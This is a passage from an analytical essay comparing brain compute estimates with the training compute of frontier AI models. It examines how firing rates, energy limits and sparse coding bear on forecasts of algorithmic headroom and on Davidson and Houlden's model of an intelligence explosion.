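Neither publication assumes a particular firing rate. The figure of 1e15 FLOP/s fits 1e14 synapses, a mean rate of 1 Hz and 10 FLOP per synaptic event, but it fits 0.1 Hz equally well if each event takes 100 FLOP. Correcting the gap for a new measurement of the firing rate therefore requires first choosing values for the number of synapses and the FLOP per event.

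The range of two to six orders of magnitude is also too narrow. Carlsmith's range for the brain, 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s, alone produces gaps of six to two orders against a training run of 1e28 FLOP. The two-to-six range therefore leaves no allowance for error in the training figure, although Davidson and Houlden name that figure as a source of uncertainty.

### How much compute frontier models use

The AI side of the comparison has since changed more than the brain side. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post about the disclosure, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which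 a model practises tasks and receives rewards. If a brain performs 1e24 FLOP over a lifetime, a training run of 1e26 FLOP uses 100 times as much computation.

Anthropic did not list the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum commenter who estimates the size of training runs, wrote that the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more than 1e26, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He considered 3e26 for Fable 5.0, which would make the gap 2.5. Outside guesses like this are unreliable. Nesov had earlier estimated 3e26 for the initial training of the Opus 4 models, and he lowered that estimate after the disclosure.

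Other developers may need more compute for similar results. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, but the company has no access to their figures.

The public information on GPT-6 concerns hardware. 财经网's *GPT6正式发布* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as OpenAI's largest training run, pretrained on more than 100,000 graphics processors in Texas. 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026) identifies the processors as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Neither report gives a number of operations.

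A rough calculation still shows that Forethought's forecast was too high. If 100,000 chips each sustained 1e15 FLOP/s, a plausible figure for that generation, they would perform about 9e26 FLOP in 100 days, and the gap would be 2.9 orders of magnitude instead of 5. To reach 1e29 FLOP, the chips would have to run for 1e9 seconds, the length of the human lifetime used in the comparison.

Smaller training runs don't prove that algorithms had less room to improve than forecasters thought. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, so developers may have already used up part of the headroom. A forecaster who infers fast progress from the low training figures should also subtract that progress from the headroom that remains. Davidson and Houlden's hypothetical researcher may also need much less than 1e28 FLOP. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an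 account of Kaplan's article, reports his view that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run. If the researcher needed 1e26 FLOP, the gap to human learning would be two orders of magnitude, the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

However, developers also use large amounts of compute outside a single training run, as 机器之心 explains, both for experiments and for generating synthetic data, which is training material that an AI writes. If a large model writes the material for a smaller one, the smaller model's training total may omit some of the compute behind its abilities. Estimates of a person's lifetime learning compute similarly leave out the computation in the brains of the teachers and writers that person learned from.

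### The gap at different firing rates

The table shows how the gap depends on the mean firing rate, assuming 1e14 synapses and 10 FLOP per synaptic event. The last three columns give the gap in orders of magnitude for a training run the size of most recent Claude models, for Davidson and Houlden's hypothetical researcher, and for Forethought's forecast of GPT-6.

| Mean rate (Hz) | Brain FLOP/s | Lifetime learning FLOP | Gap to 1e26 | Gap to 1e28 | Gap to 1e29 |
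|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1e14 | 1e23 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 1e15 | 1e24 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 10 | 1e16 | 1e25 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 100 | 1e17 | 1e26 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

With these values for the other factors, uncertainty about the firing rate changes the size of the gap between a person's compute and that of the 1e26 training run, but doesn't remove it. The corrected energy estimates of 0.2 to 1.7 Hz put the person 2.7 to 1.8 orders of magnitude below the training run, and the 6.7 Hz energy limit leaves a gap of 1.2 orders. The person would match the training run at 100 Hz, which would remove the case for headroom up to the brain's level, but the cortex has too little energy to fire at that rate.

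The value chosen for FLOP per event can reduce the headroom more. At 1 Hz, raising it from 1 to 100 shrinks the gap from three orders of magnitude to one. If the number of synapses, the firing rate and the FLOP per event can each take any value in Carlsmith's ranges, as in the earlier calculation, 90 percent of combinations give a gap between 0.9 and 3.2 orders of magnitude.

Estimates that count computation between spikes can eliminate the gap. Counting operations at every time step gives 1e17 to 1e18 per second whatever the firing rate, which puts lifetime learning at 1e26 to 1e27 operations and the gap at zero or minus one order of magnitude. A negative gap would mean that AI training already uses less compute than a person's learning does.

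The dispute between Byrnes and davidad is especially relevant here because it concerns learning. Byrnes's preferred figure of 1e13 FLOP/s gives a gap of four orders of magnitude, while davidad's 1e17 gives no gap. Lifetime learning compute has to include the compute used for learning itself, so an estimate of what it takes to run an adult's existing skills could be correct and still be much too low for this purpose.

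### What a wider gap does to a forecast

Davidson and Houlden use the gap to forecast what happens after AI takes over AI research. Their model keeps hardware fixed. Better software gives the developer more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The time each doubling takes follows from

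**next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))**

where p describes how much the pace rises when more researchers work in parallel. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, it takes more. With their median values, p = 0.3 and r = 1.2, the second doubling takes about 3 percent less time than the first.

The brain estimate enters through the limit on how good software can become. Davidson and Houlden place this limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away, with a median of 11. Four of the 11 come from the gap to human learning and the rest from possible gains beyond the brain. In the model, r falls in a straight line from its starting value to zero at the limit:

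**r = 1.2 × (1 − progress so far ÷ distance to the limit)**

It therefore reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress stops accelerating after about 1.8 orders. Moving the limit to 13 orders delays that point only to about 2.2. A firing rate 100 times lower, such as 0.1 Hz instead of 10 Hz, would move the limit from 11 to 13 orders if nothing else changed. Using 1e26 instead of 1e28 for the AI's training would move it to 9 orders, and acceleration would end after 1.5.

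Moving the limit from 11 to 13 orders of magnitude changes the pace of progress just as little. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before the takeover and that progress then becomes eight times faster, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. With their conversion of four doublings per order of magnitude, the pace peaks at 16 percent above its starting level if the limit is at 11 orders and 19 percent above it if the limit is at 13. Software doubles about 26 times in the first year with the lower limit and about 28 times with the higher one.

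The distance also affects the starting value of r, so the brain estimate matters somewhat more than this calculation suggests. Davidson and Houlden first estimate r at 1.7, then lower it for the progress they expect before AI takes over research. They put the limit about 10 orders of magnitude away, so each order of progress lowers r by 0.17, and three orders bring it down to about 1.2. If the limit were 12 orders away, each order would lower r by only 0.14, and r would start at about 1.275. From that starting value, with 13 orders left after AI takes over research, progress would accelerate for 2.8 orders instead of 2.2.

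Uncertainty about r has a larger effect. Davidson and Houlden let its starting value vary from 0.4 to 3.6. In their model, there is roughly a 40 percent chance that it is below 1, in which case progress never accelerates, wherever the limit is. If it is 3.6, progress accelerates over 72 percent of the distance to the limit, which is 7.9 orders of magnitude with the nearer limit and 9.4 with the farther one. The brain estimate therefore matters most when returns to research are high, which is also when the most extreme outcomes are possible, such as ten years of AI progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden give that outcome about a 20 percent chance.

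The straight-line fall is also a guess, and Davidson and Houlden say it could be very wrong in either direction. If returns stayed near 1.2 until the last order of magnitude before the limit, moving the limit two orders of magnitude further away would prolong the acceleration by the same amount. If returns collapsed early, perhaps because further improvements needed experiments too large for the available hardware, the position of the limit would hardly matter.

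Researchers can estimate r from AI development alone. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes the common method of dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research resources. The result can be too high, because some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and runs have been growing. That extra benefit would disappear if hardware were fixed. Davidson thinks the error is small but asks developers to publish the data needed to check this.

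In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli reaches a similar view of what needs measuring. The paper models AI research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over, and a self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. How fast algorithms become more efficient accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether it occurs, more than any other factor. Better data from AI developers would reduce that uncertainty more than better recordings of neurons would.

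### Whether the operations are comparable

Anyone who compares a lifetime with a training run assumes that a FLOP means much the same in both. Davidson and Houlden explicitly make a related assumption, that an operation is on average equally useful for AI research whether a brain or an AI performs it. Forethought concedes that GPT-6 might be more or less useful per computation than a brain.

Davidson and Houlden justify the assumption by saying it fits the AI they imagine, which replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast. At 1e15 FLOP/s per human equivalent, a company that can run 1e21 FLOP/s could support a million human equivalents, close to the 900,000 it would need to replace 1,000 researchers in this way.

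The firing rate can therefore affect the forecast in a second way. If the mean rate were ten times lower and the brain needed only 1e14 FLOP/s, the same hardware would support ten million human equivalents. In Davidson and Houlden's simple model of research, ten times as many workers in parallel raise the pace by a factor of 10^0.3, or about two. Moving the limit by two orders of magnitude has a much smaller effect. Their results don't include the effect of extra workers because they fix the number and speed of the copies by definition. A lower brain estimate would then mean that the AI needs less hardware, so it could arrive sooner.

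The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected comparisons of this kind in a 2021 critique of "biological anchors", a method that uses quantities from biology to forecast when developers will be able to train human-level AI. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. A synaptic event and a multiplication on a chip are different physical processes, and the algorithms that use them may have little in common. On this view, the figure of 1e24 FLOP for a lifetime is not a standard for judging an AI's efficiency.

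One reply is that a brain compute estimate already includes the conversion. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for a computer to do what the brain does, including learning, then some program could learn what a person learns with 1e24 FLOP, even if nobody knows how to write it. The objection then becomes a serious doubt about the estimate, because nobody has built such a program and experts disagree about how much computation learning takes.

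This reply works better for a limit on software than for a forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. An efficient program could exist without people or AI systems finding it soon, so Yudkowsky's objection is strong against forecasts of human-level AI soon after hardware reaches the brain's level. A limit on software requires only that such a program is possible. But Davidson and Houlden also use the distance to that limit to determine how quickly research becomes harder, and the existence of an efficient program does not justify that step.

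A brain also starts with structure that evolution produced, whereas an AI's training usually starts from random numbers. Some of the training may therefore do work that evolution did for people. But people can't inherit a finished set of synaptic weights. Davidson and Houlden put the information in the human genome at about 1e9 bits, which is one bit for every 100,000 synapses in a brain with 1e14. The genome could still contain a very good learning algorithm that evolution found through an enormous search. The closest equivalent in AI is the experimentation that goes into designing the network and its training method. The computation in a single training run excludes those experiments, just as the computation in a lifetime excludes evolution's search. On that reasoning, it is fair to compare a lifetime with a single run, apart from any advantage that inborn knowledge gives the person.

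### Which abilities to match

The formula for the gap also assumes that the person and the AI end up with the same ability, but current models don't match people evenly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems almost no one can solve. The model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. Models also differ from each other in their strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model a record 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but 164 on the matching index for software engineering, behind 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

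A model therefore has a different gap for each ability. If a model trained with 1e26 FLOP is far better than people at mathematics, a smaller run would have been enough to equal them, so the gap for mathematics is less than two orders of magnitude. Where the model is worse than people, developers would need a larger run with the same algorithms, so the gap is more than two orders. For example, if equalling a person took 1e25 FLOP for one task and 1e28 for another, the gaps would be one and four orders, using the same brain estimate of 1e24 FLOP.

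Averaging over many abilities doesn't solve the problem, because different measures rank the models differently. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, and lower is better. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902. But o3 scored higher on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, 149 against 137. Reinforcement learning explains the difference, because it raises ability without lowering pretraining loss. Matching people and models by loss would therefore give a different gap from matching them by the index.

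Davidson and Houlden make the comparison clearer by choosing a single occupation, because an AI that can replace an AI researcher has a definite human counterpart, whatever else it can do. But nobody knows how much compute training such a system takes, so their figure of 1e28 FLOP is a supposition. Recent Claude models were actually trained with about 1e26 FLOP, but their abilities don't correspond to those of any one person.

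The breadth of these systems is a reason to expect a smaller gap. A person's 1e24 FLOP covers one education, while a language model learns many subjects and languages in a single training run. If a model trained with 1e26 FLOP could do the work of 100 people from different professions, their lifetimes would also total 1e26 FLOP, and there would be no gap. But that total counts the things they all learned, such as walking, talking and reading, 100 times, and a model with human-like efficiency would have to learn them only once. If 20 of each person's 30 years went on shared knowledge, the 100 people's learning would be equivalent to 34 separate lifetimes, or 3.4e25 FLOP, and the gap would be 0.5 orders of magnitude. Accounting for breadth in this way reduces the gap by 1.5 orders of magnitude, which is more than the whole difference between the lowest and highest corrected energy estimates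 of the firing rate.

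## Whether sparse firing points to room beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden's median estimate includes eleven orders of magnitude of headroom, about seven of them beyond the brain. Low firing rates could be relevant to those seven, but they support two opposite interpretations.

On one reading, the cortex has far more neurons than its energy supply can keep active at once, so a machine with similar wiring and a better power supply could do more. On the other reading, sparse firing is an efficient code, in which each rare spike carries a lot of information and extra spikes would add little.

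### The most efficient active fraction

Levy and Baxter worked out in 1996 how many neurons should be active if the aim is to get the most information from each unit of energy. In the simplest version, each neuron is either active or silent during a short time window, independently of the others. If p is the active fraction, the average information per neuron, in bits, is

**H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

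This is highest, at 1 bit, when half the neurons are active, because each neuron's state is then hardest to predict. Let a silent neuron use 1 unit of energy and an active one r units. The average energy per neuron is

**E = 1 + (r − 1)p**

At the value of p that maximises H ÷ E, a small increase in p raises H and E by the same proportion. The slope of H is log₂((1 − p) ÷ p) and the slope of E is r − 1, so

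**E × log₂((1 − p) ÷ p) = H × (r − 1)**

After multiplying out, most of the terms cancel. What remains is log₂ p = r log₂(1 − p), or

**p = (1 − p)^r**

The table gives the solution for three values of r.

| Energy of an active neuron relative to a silent one (r) | Best active fraction | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
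| 10 | 16.5% | 0.65 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.05 |

The best fraction of active neurons falls as firing takes more energy, but it never reaches zero, because silent neurons use energy too and a population that never fires carries no information.

Lennie applied this result to the human cortex. By his figures, ten spikes in 200 milliseconds use more than 100 times as much energy as maintaining the resting potential for that long, which puts the best fraction of active neurons at about 3 percent. With a similar model, he got 1 to 4 percent for a group of neurons that can represent 100 to 1,000 different things. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* predicts that at most 15 percent of neurons are active at once in rodents.

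These figures can be reconciled fairly easily because r depends on how fast an active neuron fires. In Levy and Baxter's formula, a best fraction of 15 percent corresponds to an r of about 12, which a neuron on the original rodent energy budget reaches at roughly 7 Hz. At 50 Hz, the rate Lennie assumes, r would be about 80 in a rodent and the best fraction about 4 percent.

The result also depends on how much energy is attributed to a silent neuron. Schreiber (2002) found a similar optimum for groups of ion channels, and counted the energy needed to build the system and keep it ready as part of its fixed energy use. Lennie's comparison leaves out housekeeping energy. If each silent neuron's share of that energy is added, his figures give an r just under 50 and a best fraction of about 6 percent.

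All of these fractions are well above the 1 neuron in 312, or 0.32 percent, that Lennie thinks the whole cortex has enough energy to keep active. With r at 100, a population that sparse would get only about half as much information from each unit of energy as one with 3.3 percent of its neurons active. This seems to favour the first reading, in which the cortex is underpowered.

Lennie's explanation is that the optimum applies only to the small part of the cortex in use at a given time, and that the brain moves its energy to where a task needs it. That could make sense for specialised regions, since neurons that process sound contribute little to reading a map. It would also restrict how many tasks a person can do at once, and a machine without the energy limit might avoid that restriction.

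The corrected energy estimates would let 0.4 to 3.4 percent of neurons fire at 50 Hz, which weakens the evidence that the cortex is short of energy. At the top of that range, the whole cortex could run at Levy and Baxter's optimum. The tenfold uncertainty in the firing rate therefore leaves it unclear whether the cortex has too little energy or about the right amount.

The model is crude. It leaves out noise, and Treves and Panzeri (1999) doubt that a distribution of firing rates that is best without noise has any particular value once noise is present. They add that other assumptions lead to different optimal distributions. The model also measures how many different patterns a population of neurons can produce, not how well it solves a problem.

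### What changes when energy is cheap

Cheaper energy does not change the best fraction of active neurons if it reduces the cost of active and silent neurons by the same factor, because r stays the same. But it does change what a designer would want to maximise. A designer with plenty of energy but a fixed number of neurons would maximise information per neuron, which means having half of them active.

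With r at 100, going from 3.3 to 50 percent active gives 4.7 times as much information for about 12 times as much energy. Going from Lennie's 0.32 percent to 50 percent gives 32 times as much information for 38 times as much energy. By this measure, unlimited power would increase information by at most about 1.5 orders of magnitude in a cortex as sparse as Lennie's figure implies, and by less in one that fires more.

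Even that gain would not be algorithmic headroom if operations are counted by synaptic events. Raising the share of active neurons from 1 in 312 to 1 in 2 multiplies the number of events by 156 but the information by only 32, so each event carries about a fifth as much information. The brain with a larger energy supply would be more capable because it performed more operations, much as an AI developer can get a better model by buying more chips.

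Counting operations by time step gives the opposite answer, because the extra spikes add no operations and the information per operation rises 32-fold. The first reading therefore implies room for better algorithms only if synapses need computation even when idle.

### Mice that saved energy without firing less

One way to test whether the cortex is short of energy is to reduce the supply and observe the effect. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until they weighed 15 percent less. Before each session, the researchers let the mice eat their fill so that hunger itself would not affect the results. They then recorded from excitatory neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the visual cortex while the mice watched films of natural scenes.

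The excitatory currents flowing into these neurons were 29 percent smaller than in well-fed mice, and reversing them would have taken 29 percent less ATP. Imaging with a fluorescent ATP sensor confirmed that the tissue used energy more slowly. But the neurons fired at the same rate as in well-fed mice. Their resting voltage was 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold and their membranes were less leaky, so a smaller current could trigger a spike.

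The saving made the neurons less precise. Many neurons in the visual cortex respond best to edges at a particular angle, and in the food-restricted mice they responded to a 32 percent wider range of angles. Because the neurons were closer to threshold, random voltage fluctuations set off more spikes in response to the wrong angles. A computer program using the activity of many neurons could still tell a scene in the home cage from one outdoors, but it was worse at telling apart similar scenes from the same place.

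Food restriction also changed the mice's behaviour in a task where they had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform. Both groups did equally well when the stripes differed by 10 degrees, but the food-restricted mice did worse at 7.5 degrees. At 5 degrees the groups did not differ significantly.

This is good evidence that precision in the cortex takes energy, and that a brain with less energy performs worse. It does not show that a brain with more than the normal supply would perform better. Padamsey and colleagues restored the neurons' precision by giving food-restricted mice leptin, a hormone that fat cells release. The mice apparently had enough energy for precise vision on their reduced diet, but lost precision because low leptin signalled that their reserves were shrinking. The limit on the energy their cortex used therefore looks more like one set by evolution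 than a hard physical limit.

The experiment also suggests that firing rates are an unreliable measure of energy shortage. An estimate based on synaptic events would be the same for both groups, although one of them saw less precisely. *Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* likewise found, in a computer model, that a cortical area can adapt to scarce energy by weakening its synapses. It remains unclear how general the effect is. The mice were all male, and the title of the follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, indicates that males and females respond differently.

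### Task information in apparently unresponsive neurons

The first reading also assumes that the cortex has spare neurons that a brain with more energy could use. But some neurons that look spare are informative. Insanally, Carcea and colleagues (2019), in *Spike-timing-dependent ensemble encoding by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, trained 15 rats to poke their noses into a port when they heard a 4-kilohertz tone and to ignore other tones. They recorded from 177 neurons in the auditory cortex and a frontal area. By the usual tests, 107 of these (60 percent) would count as unrelated to the task, because their average firing rates neither changed with the tones nor rose or fell steadily during a trial.

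The team then looked at the gaps between spikes. Two spike trains can have the same average rate but different gaps, and a neuron might produce a certain gap slightly more often after the target tone than after other tones. For each neuron, a program learned how common each gap was in each case. It then went through a new trial gap by gap, updating the probability that the rat had heard the target.

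Of the 107 apparently unresponsive neurons, 28 carried significant information about the type of tone and 32 about the rat's choice. Among the 70 responsive neurons, the figures were 39 and 43, so the unresponsive neurons were about half as likely to be informative. They also seemed to matter for behaviour, because including more of them in a small group of neurons improved the program's predictions of when a rat would make a mistake.

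This supports the second reading in two ways. Neurons that seem idle may already be in use, and the timing of spikes can carry information that a model with only active and silent neurons leaves out. If a brain uses timing, each spike carries more information, so there is less to gain from adding spikes. *Dynamic gating of perceptual flexibility by non-classically responsive cortical neurons*, a later study in mice, reports that learning preferentially recruits these seemingly idle neurons in the auditory cortex.

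However, these neurons fired often enough for Insanally and colleagues to record and sort their spikes, so they are not the silent neurons that electrodes miss. Their firing rates did not follow the task, and most of the neurons also carried no significant information about either the tone or the choice. Their spikes may have served some other function, or none.

### Davidson and Houlden's gains beyond human learning

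Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement beyond the brain without using firing rates. They list seven ways an AI could learn more efficiently than a person and guess how large each gain would be. The last column of the table shows whether each gain could depend on limits to the brain's firing or energy.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Orders of magnitude | Could it rest on firing or energy limits? |
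|---|---|---|---|
| More training data for a brain-sized network | 10 to 100,000 | 1 to 5 | Hardly |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | No |
| Better-quality data | 3 to 300 | 0.5 to 2.5 | No |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 | 0.5 to 2 | Partly |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | Possibly |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 | 0.5 to 1.5 | No |
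| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 | 0.5 to 1 | No |
| **Total** | | **4 to 14** | |

The largest item rests on the Chinchilla scaling rule, under which a language model makes the best use of its training compute with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. If synapses are the brain's parameters, 1e14 of them would need 2e15 pieces of data. Davidson and Houlden count one piece per second for a person over 30 years, or about 1e9, which is two million times too few. A smaller network trained on more data could then reach the same ability with much less computation.

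The firing rate makes little difference to this argument. If only synapses that receive a spike within a given second counted as parameters, about 15 percent would count at 0.16 Hz, assuming all neurons fired at that rate, and the person would still be short of data by a factor of 300,000. The main doubt, which Davidson and Houlden acknowledge, is whether a rule for language models applies to brains at all.

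Energy affects the estimate mainly through the brain's physical constraints. Davidson and Houlden mention that signals travel slowly across the brain, that distant parts of it cannot share weights, and that a synapse can learn only from what happens near it. A tight energy supply would fit on this list, though they do not include it. If the estimate left out physical constraints entirely, the total would still be 3.5 to 12 orders of magnitude. Human variation might also partly reflect how much computation different brains perform. Davidson and Houlden roughly equate a doubling of lifetime learning compute with 30 IQ points.

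They cut the upper end of the total from 14 to 10 orders of magnitude because some gains may be counted under more than one heading. For example, an AI that learns with a rule no synapse could follow has both escaped a physical constraint and improved its learning algorithm, but this is a single gain. Similarly, the hours a person spends on irrelevant material also contribute to the shortage of useful data. The size of the cut is a guess, and they leave the lower end at 4 although the same overlaps would reduce it.

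A forecaster who added sparse firing to Davidson and Houlden's list as an eighth item would risk another kind of double counting. A lower firing rate already widens the gap between AI training and human learning, so adding further room because the brain fires too little would count the same low rate twice. More firing also means more compute, whereas the list covers gains in ability with training compute held fixed.

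They admit that their list involves a fair amount of guesswork. As a reason for doubt, they note that the gains would be much larger than any on record. The largest recorded gain they cite is two orders of magnitude in three years, in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2.

### Cannell's case that the brain is near its limits

Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is already close to the practical limits for a computer of its kind. If so, most of the possible improvement in hardware will already have happened by the time AI matches the brain. If the brain were instead six orders of magnitude from those limits, hardware could still improve a millionfold after that point, perhaps very quickly.

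He compares the brain's power supply of about 10 watts with the minimum power its operations could take. He assumes 2e14 synapses and a mean firing rate of about 0.5 Hz, or 1e14 synaptic events per second, each worth between one and ten simple operations. He estimates that an analog device needs about 100,000 charge carriers to multiply with 8-bit precision. At the low voltages found in neurons, the brain's synapses would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. Sending signals along its axons and dendrites would take a similar amount. That puts the brain within about one order of magnitude of this minimum.

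More spikes mean more necessary work, so a higher firing rate makes the brain look closer to its limit. At 10 Hz, the synapses alone would need 2 to 20 watts, which could exceed the brain's whole power supply. At 0.2 Hz, they would need only 0.04 to 0.4 watts. Cannell writes that the average rate is not very uncertain. His figure of 0.5 Hz falls within the corrected energy estimates, but those span almost a factor of ten.

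His figure for wiring also does not quite fit his firing rate. He assumes each axon carries 10 bits per second, but spikes that arrive at random at an average of 0.5 Hz can carry at most about 6, if the receiving neuron can tell their timing to the millisecond. The error is small compared with the rest of the estimate.

The main reply, *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, argues that Cannell's limits come from engineering, not physics. The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, called Landauer's limit, of about 0.02 electronvolts at room temperature, but they set no minimum for moving a bit from one place to another. A digital multiplication of two 8-bit numbers could in principle use less than 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog version uses about 6,000.

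Cannell replied that he meant the limits for conventional computers, which turn the energy of each bit into heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He thought computers that recover this energy may never be practical at room temperature. The physicist Jess Riedel, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), also thought it very unlikely that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. David Wolpert's view, in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), was closer to Cannell's. He suggested that an organ that uses so much energy has probably come under strong pressure to save it.

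Other critics think energy is the wrong thing to measure. Commenters on *Brain Efficiency* compared the brain to a bird, which flies very efficiently. An airliner burns far more energy but crosses an ocean faster, and jet fuel is cheap. One commenter wrote that an energy bill of $2,000 a year for each human-level AI would be nothing.

Another commenter pointed to algorithms that the brain cannot use because its neurons are slow. By Cannell's figures, each step takes about 10 milliseconds, so a method of recognising images that needed 1,000 steps in sequence would take ten seconds. Brains would not have evolved to use it, even if it needed far fewer operations in total. Cannell conceded that he should have discussed this, but replied that running many operations in parallel, close to memory, usually saves energy. This limit depends on how quickly neurons can respond, so a better estimate of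 their average firing rate would not affect it.

Cannell himself says that the article does not directly address software, which is its most important gap on the question of headroom. Elsewhere in the debate, he argues that there is limited room for better software because developers have succeeded by scaling up networks that resemble the brain, as he had predicted. He calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". The success of these networks shows that brain-like learning works well, but it does not rule out better methods.

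Cannell therefore disagrees with Davidson and Houlden less than he seems to. His calculation is about how much energy each operation takes, while theirs is about how much an AI can learn from a given number of operations. A brain could be within a factor of ten of the best conventional hardware in energy per operation and still learn many orders of magnitude less from each operation than the best learning method would.

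### How much of the gain from sparsity AI already has

If sparse activity helps make the brain efficient, AI developers could copy it, and to some extent they already do. For example, mixture-of-experts models can match dense models trained with up to about six times as much compute (0.8 orders of magnitude).

Any gap calculated from the training compute of a mixture-of-experts model already includes the benefit of that design, because the compute total includes only the parameters in use. A forecaster who then added the benefit to the gap would count it twice.

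Greater sparsity may bring further savings, but with diminishing returns. Going from one active parameter in 8 to one in 30 made the models almost four times sparser but only doubled the saving. If that trend continued to one in 312, the fraction Lennie calculated for neurons in the cortex, the saving would roughly triple. This is a long extrapolation, and it treats blocks of parameters as if they were neurons.

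The savings from finer sparsity, in which single units switch off, depend on the hardware. On a chip built for dense multiplication, a silent unit uses as much energy as an active one, so r is 1 in Levy and Baxter's terms. Chips that skip zeros would raise r and make sparse activity worthwhile, as it is in the brain. They could cut the work several-fold if most of the numbers inside a network are zero, but part of that gain would come from better hardware rather than a better algorithm.
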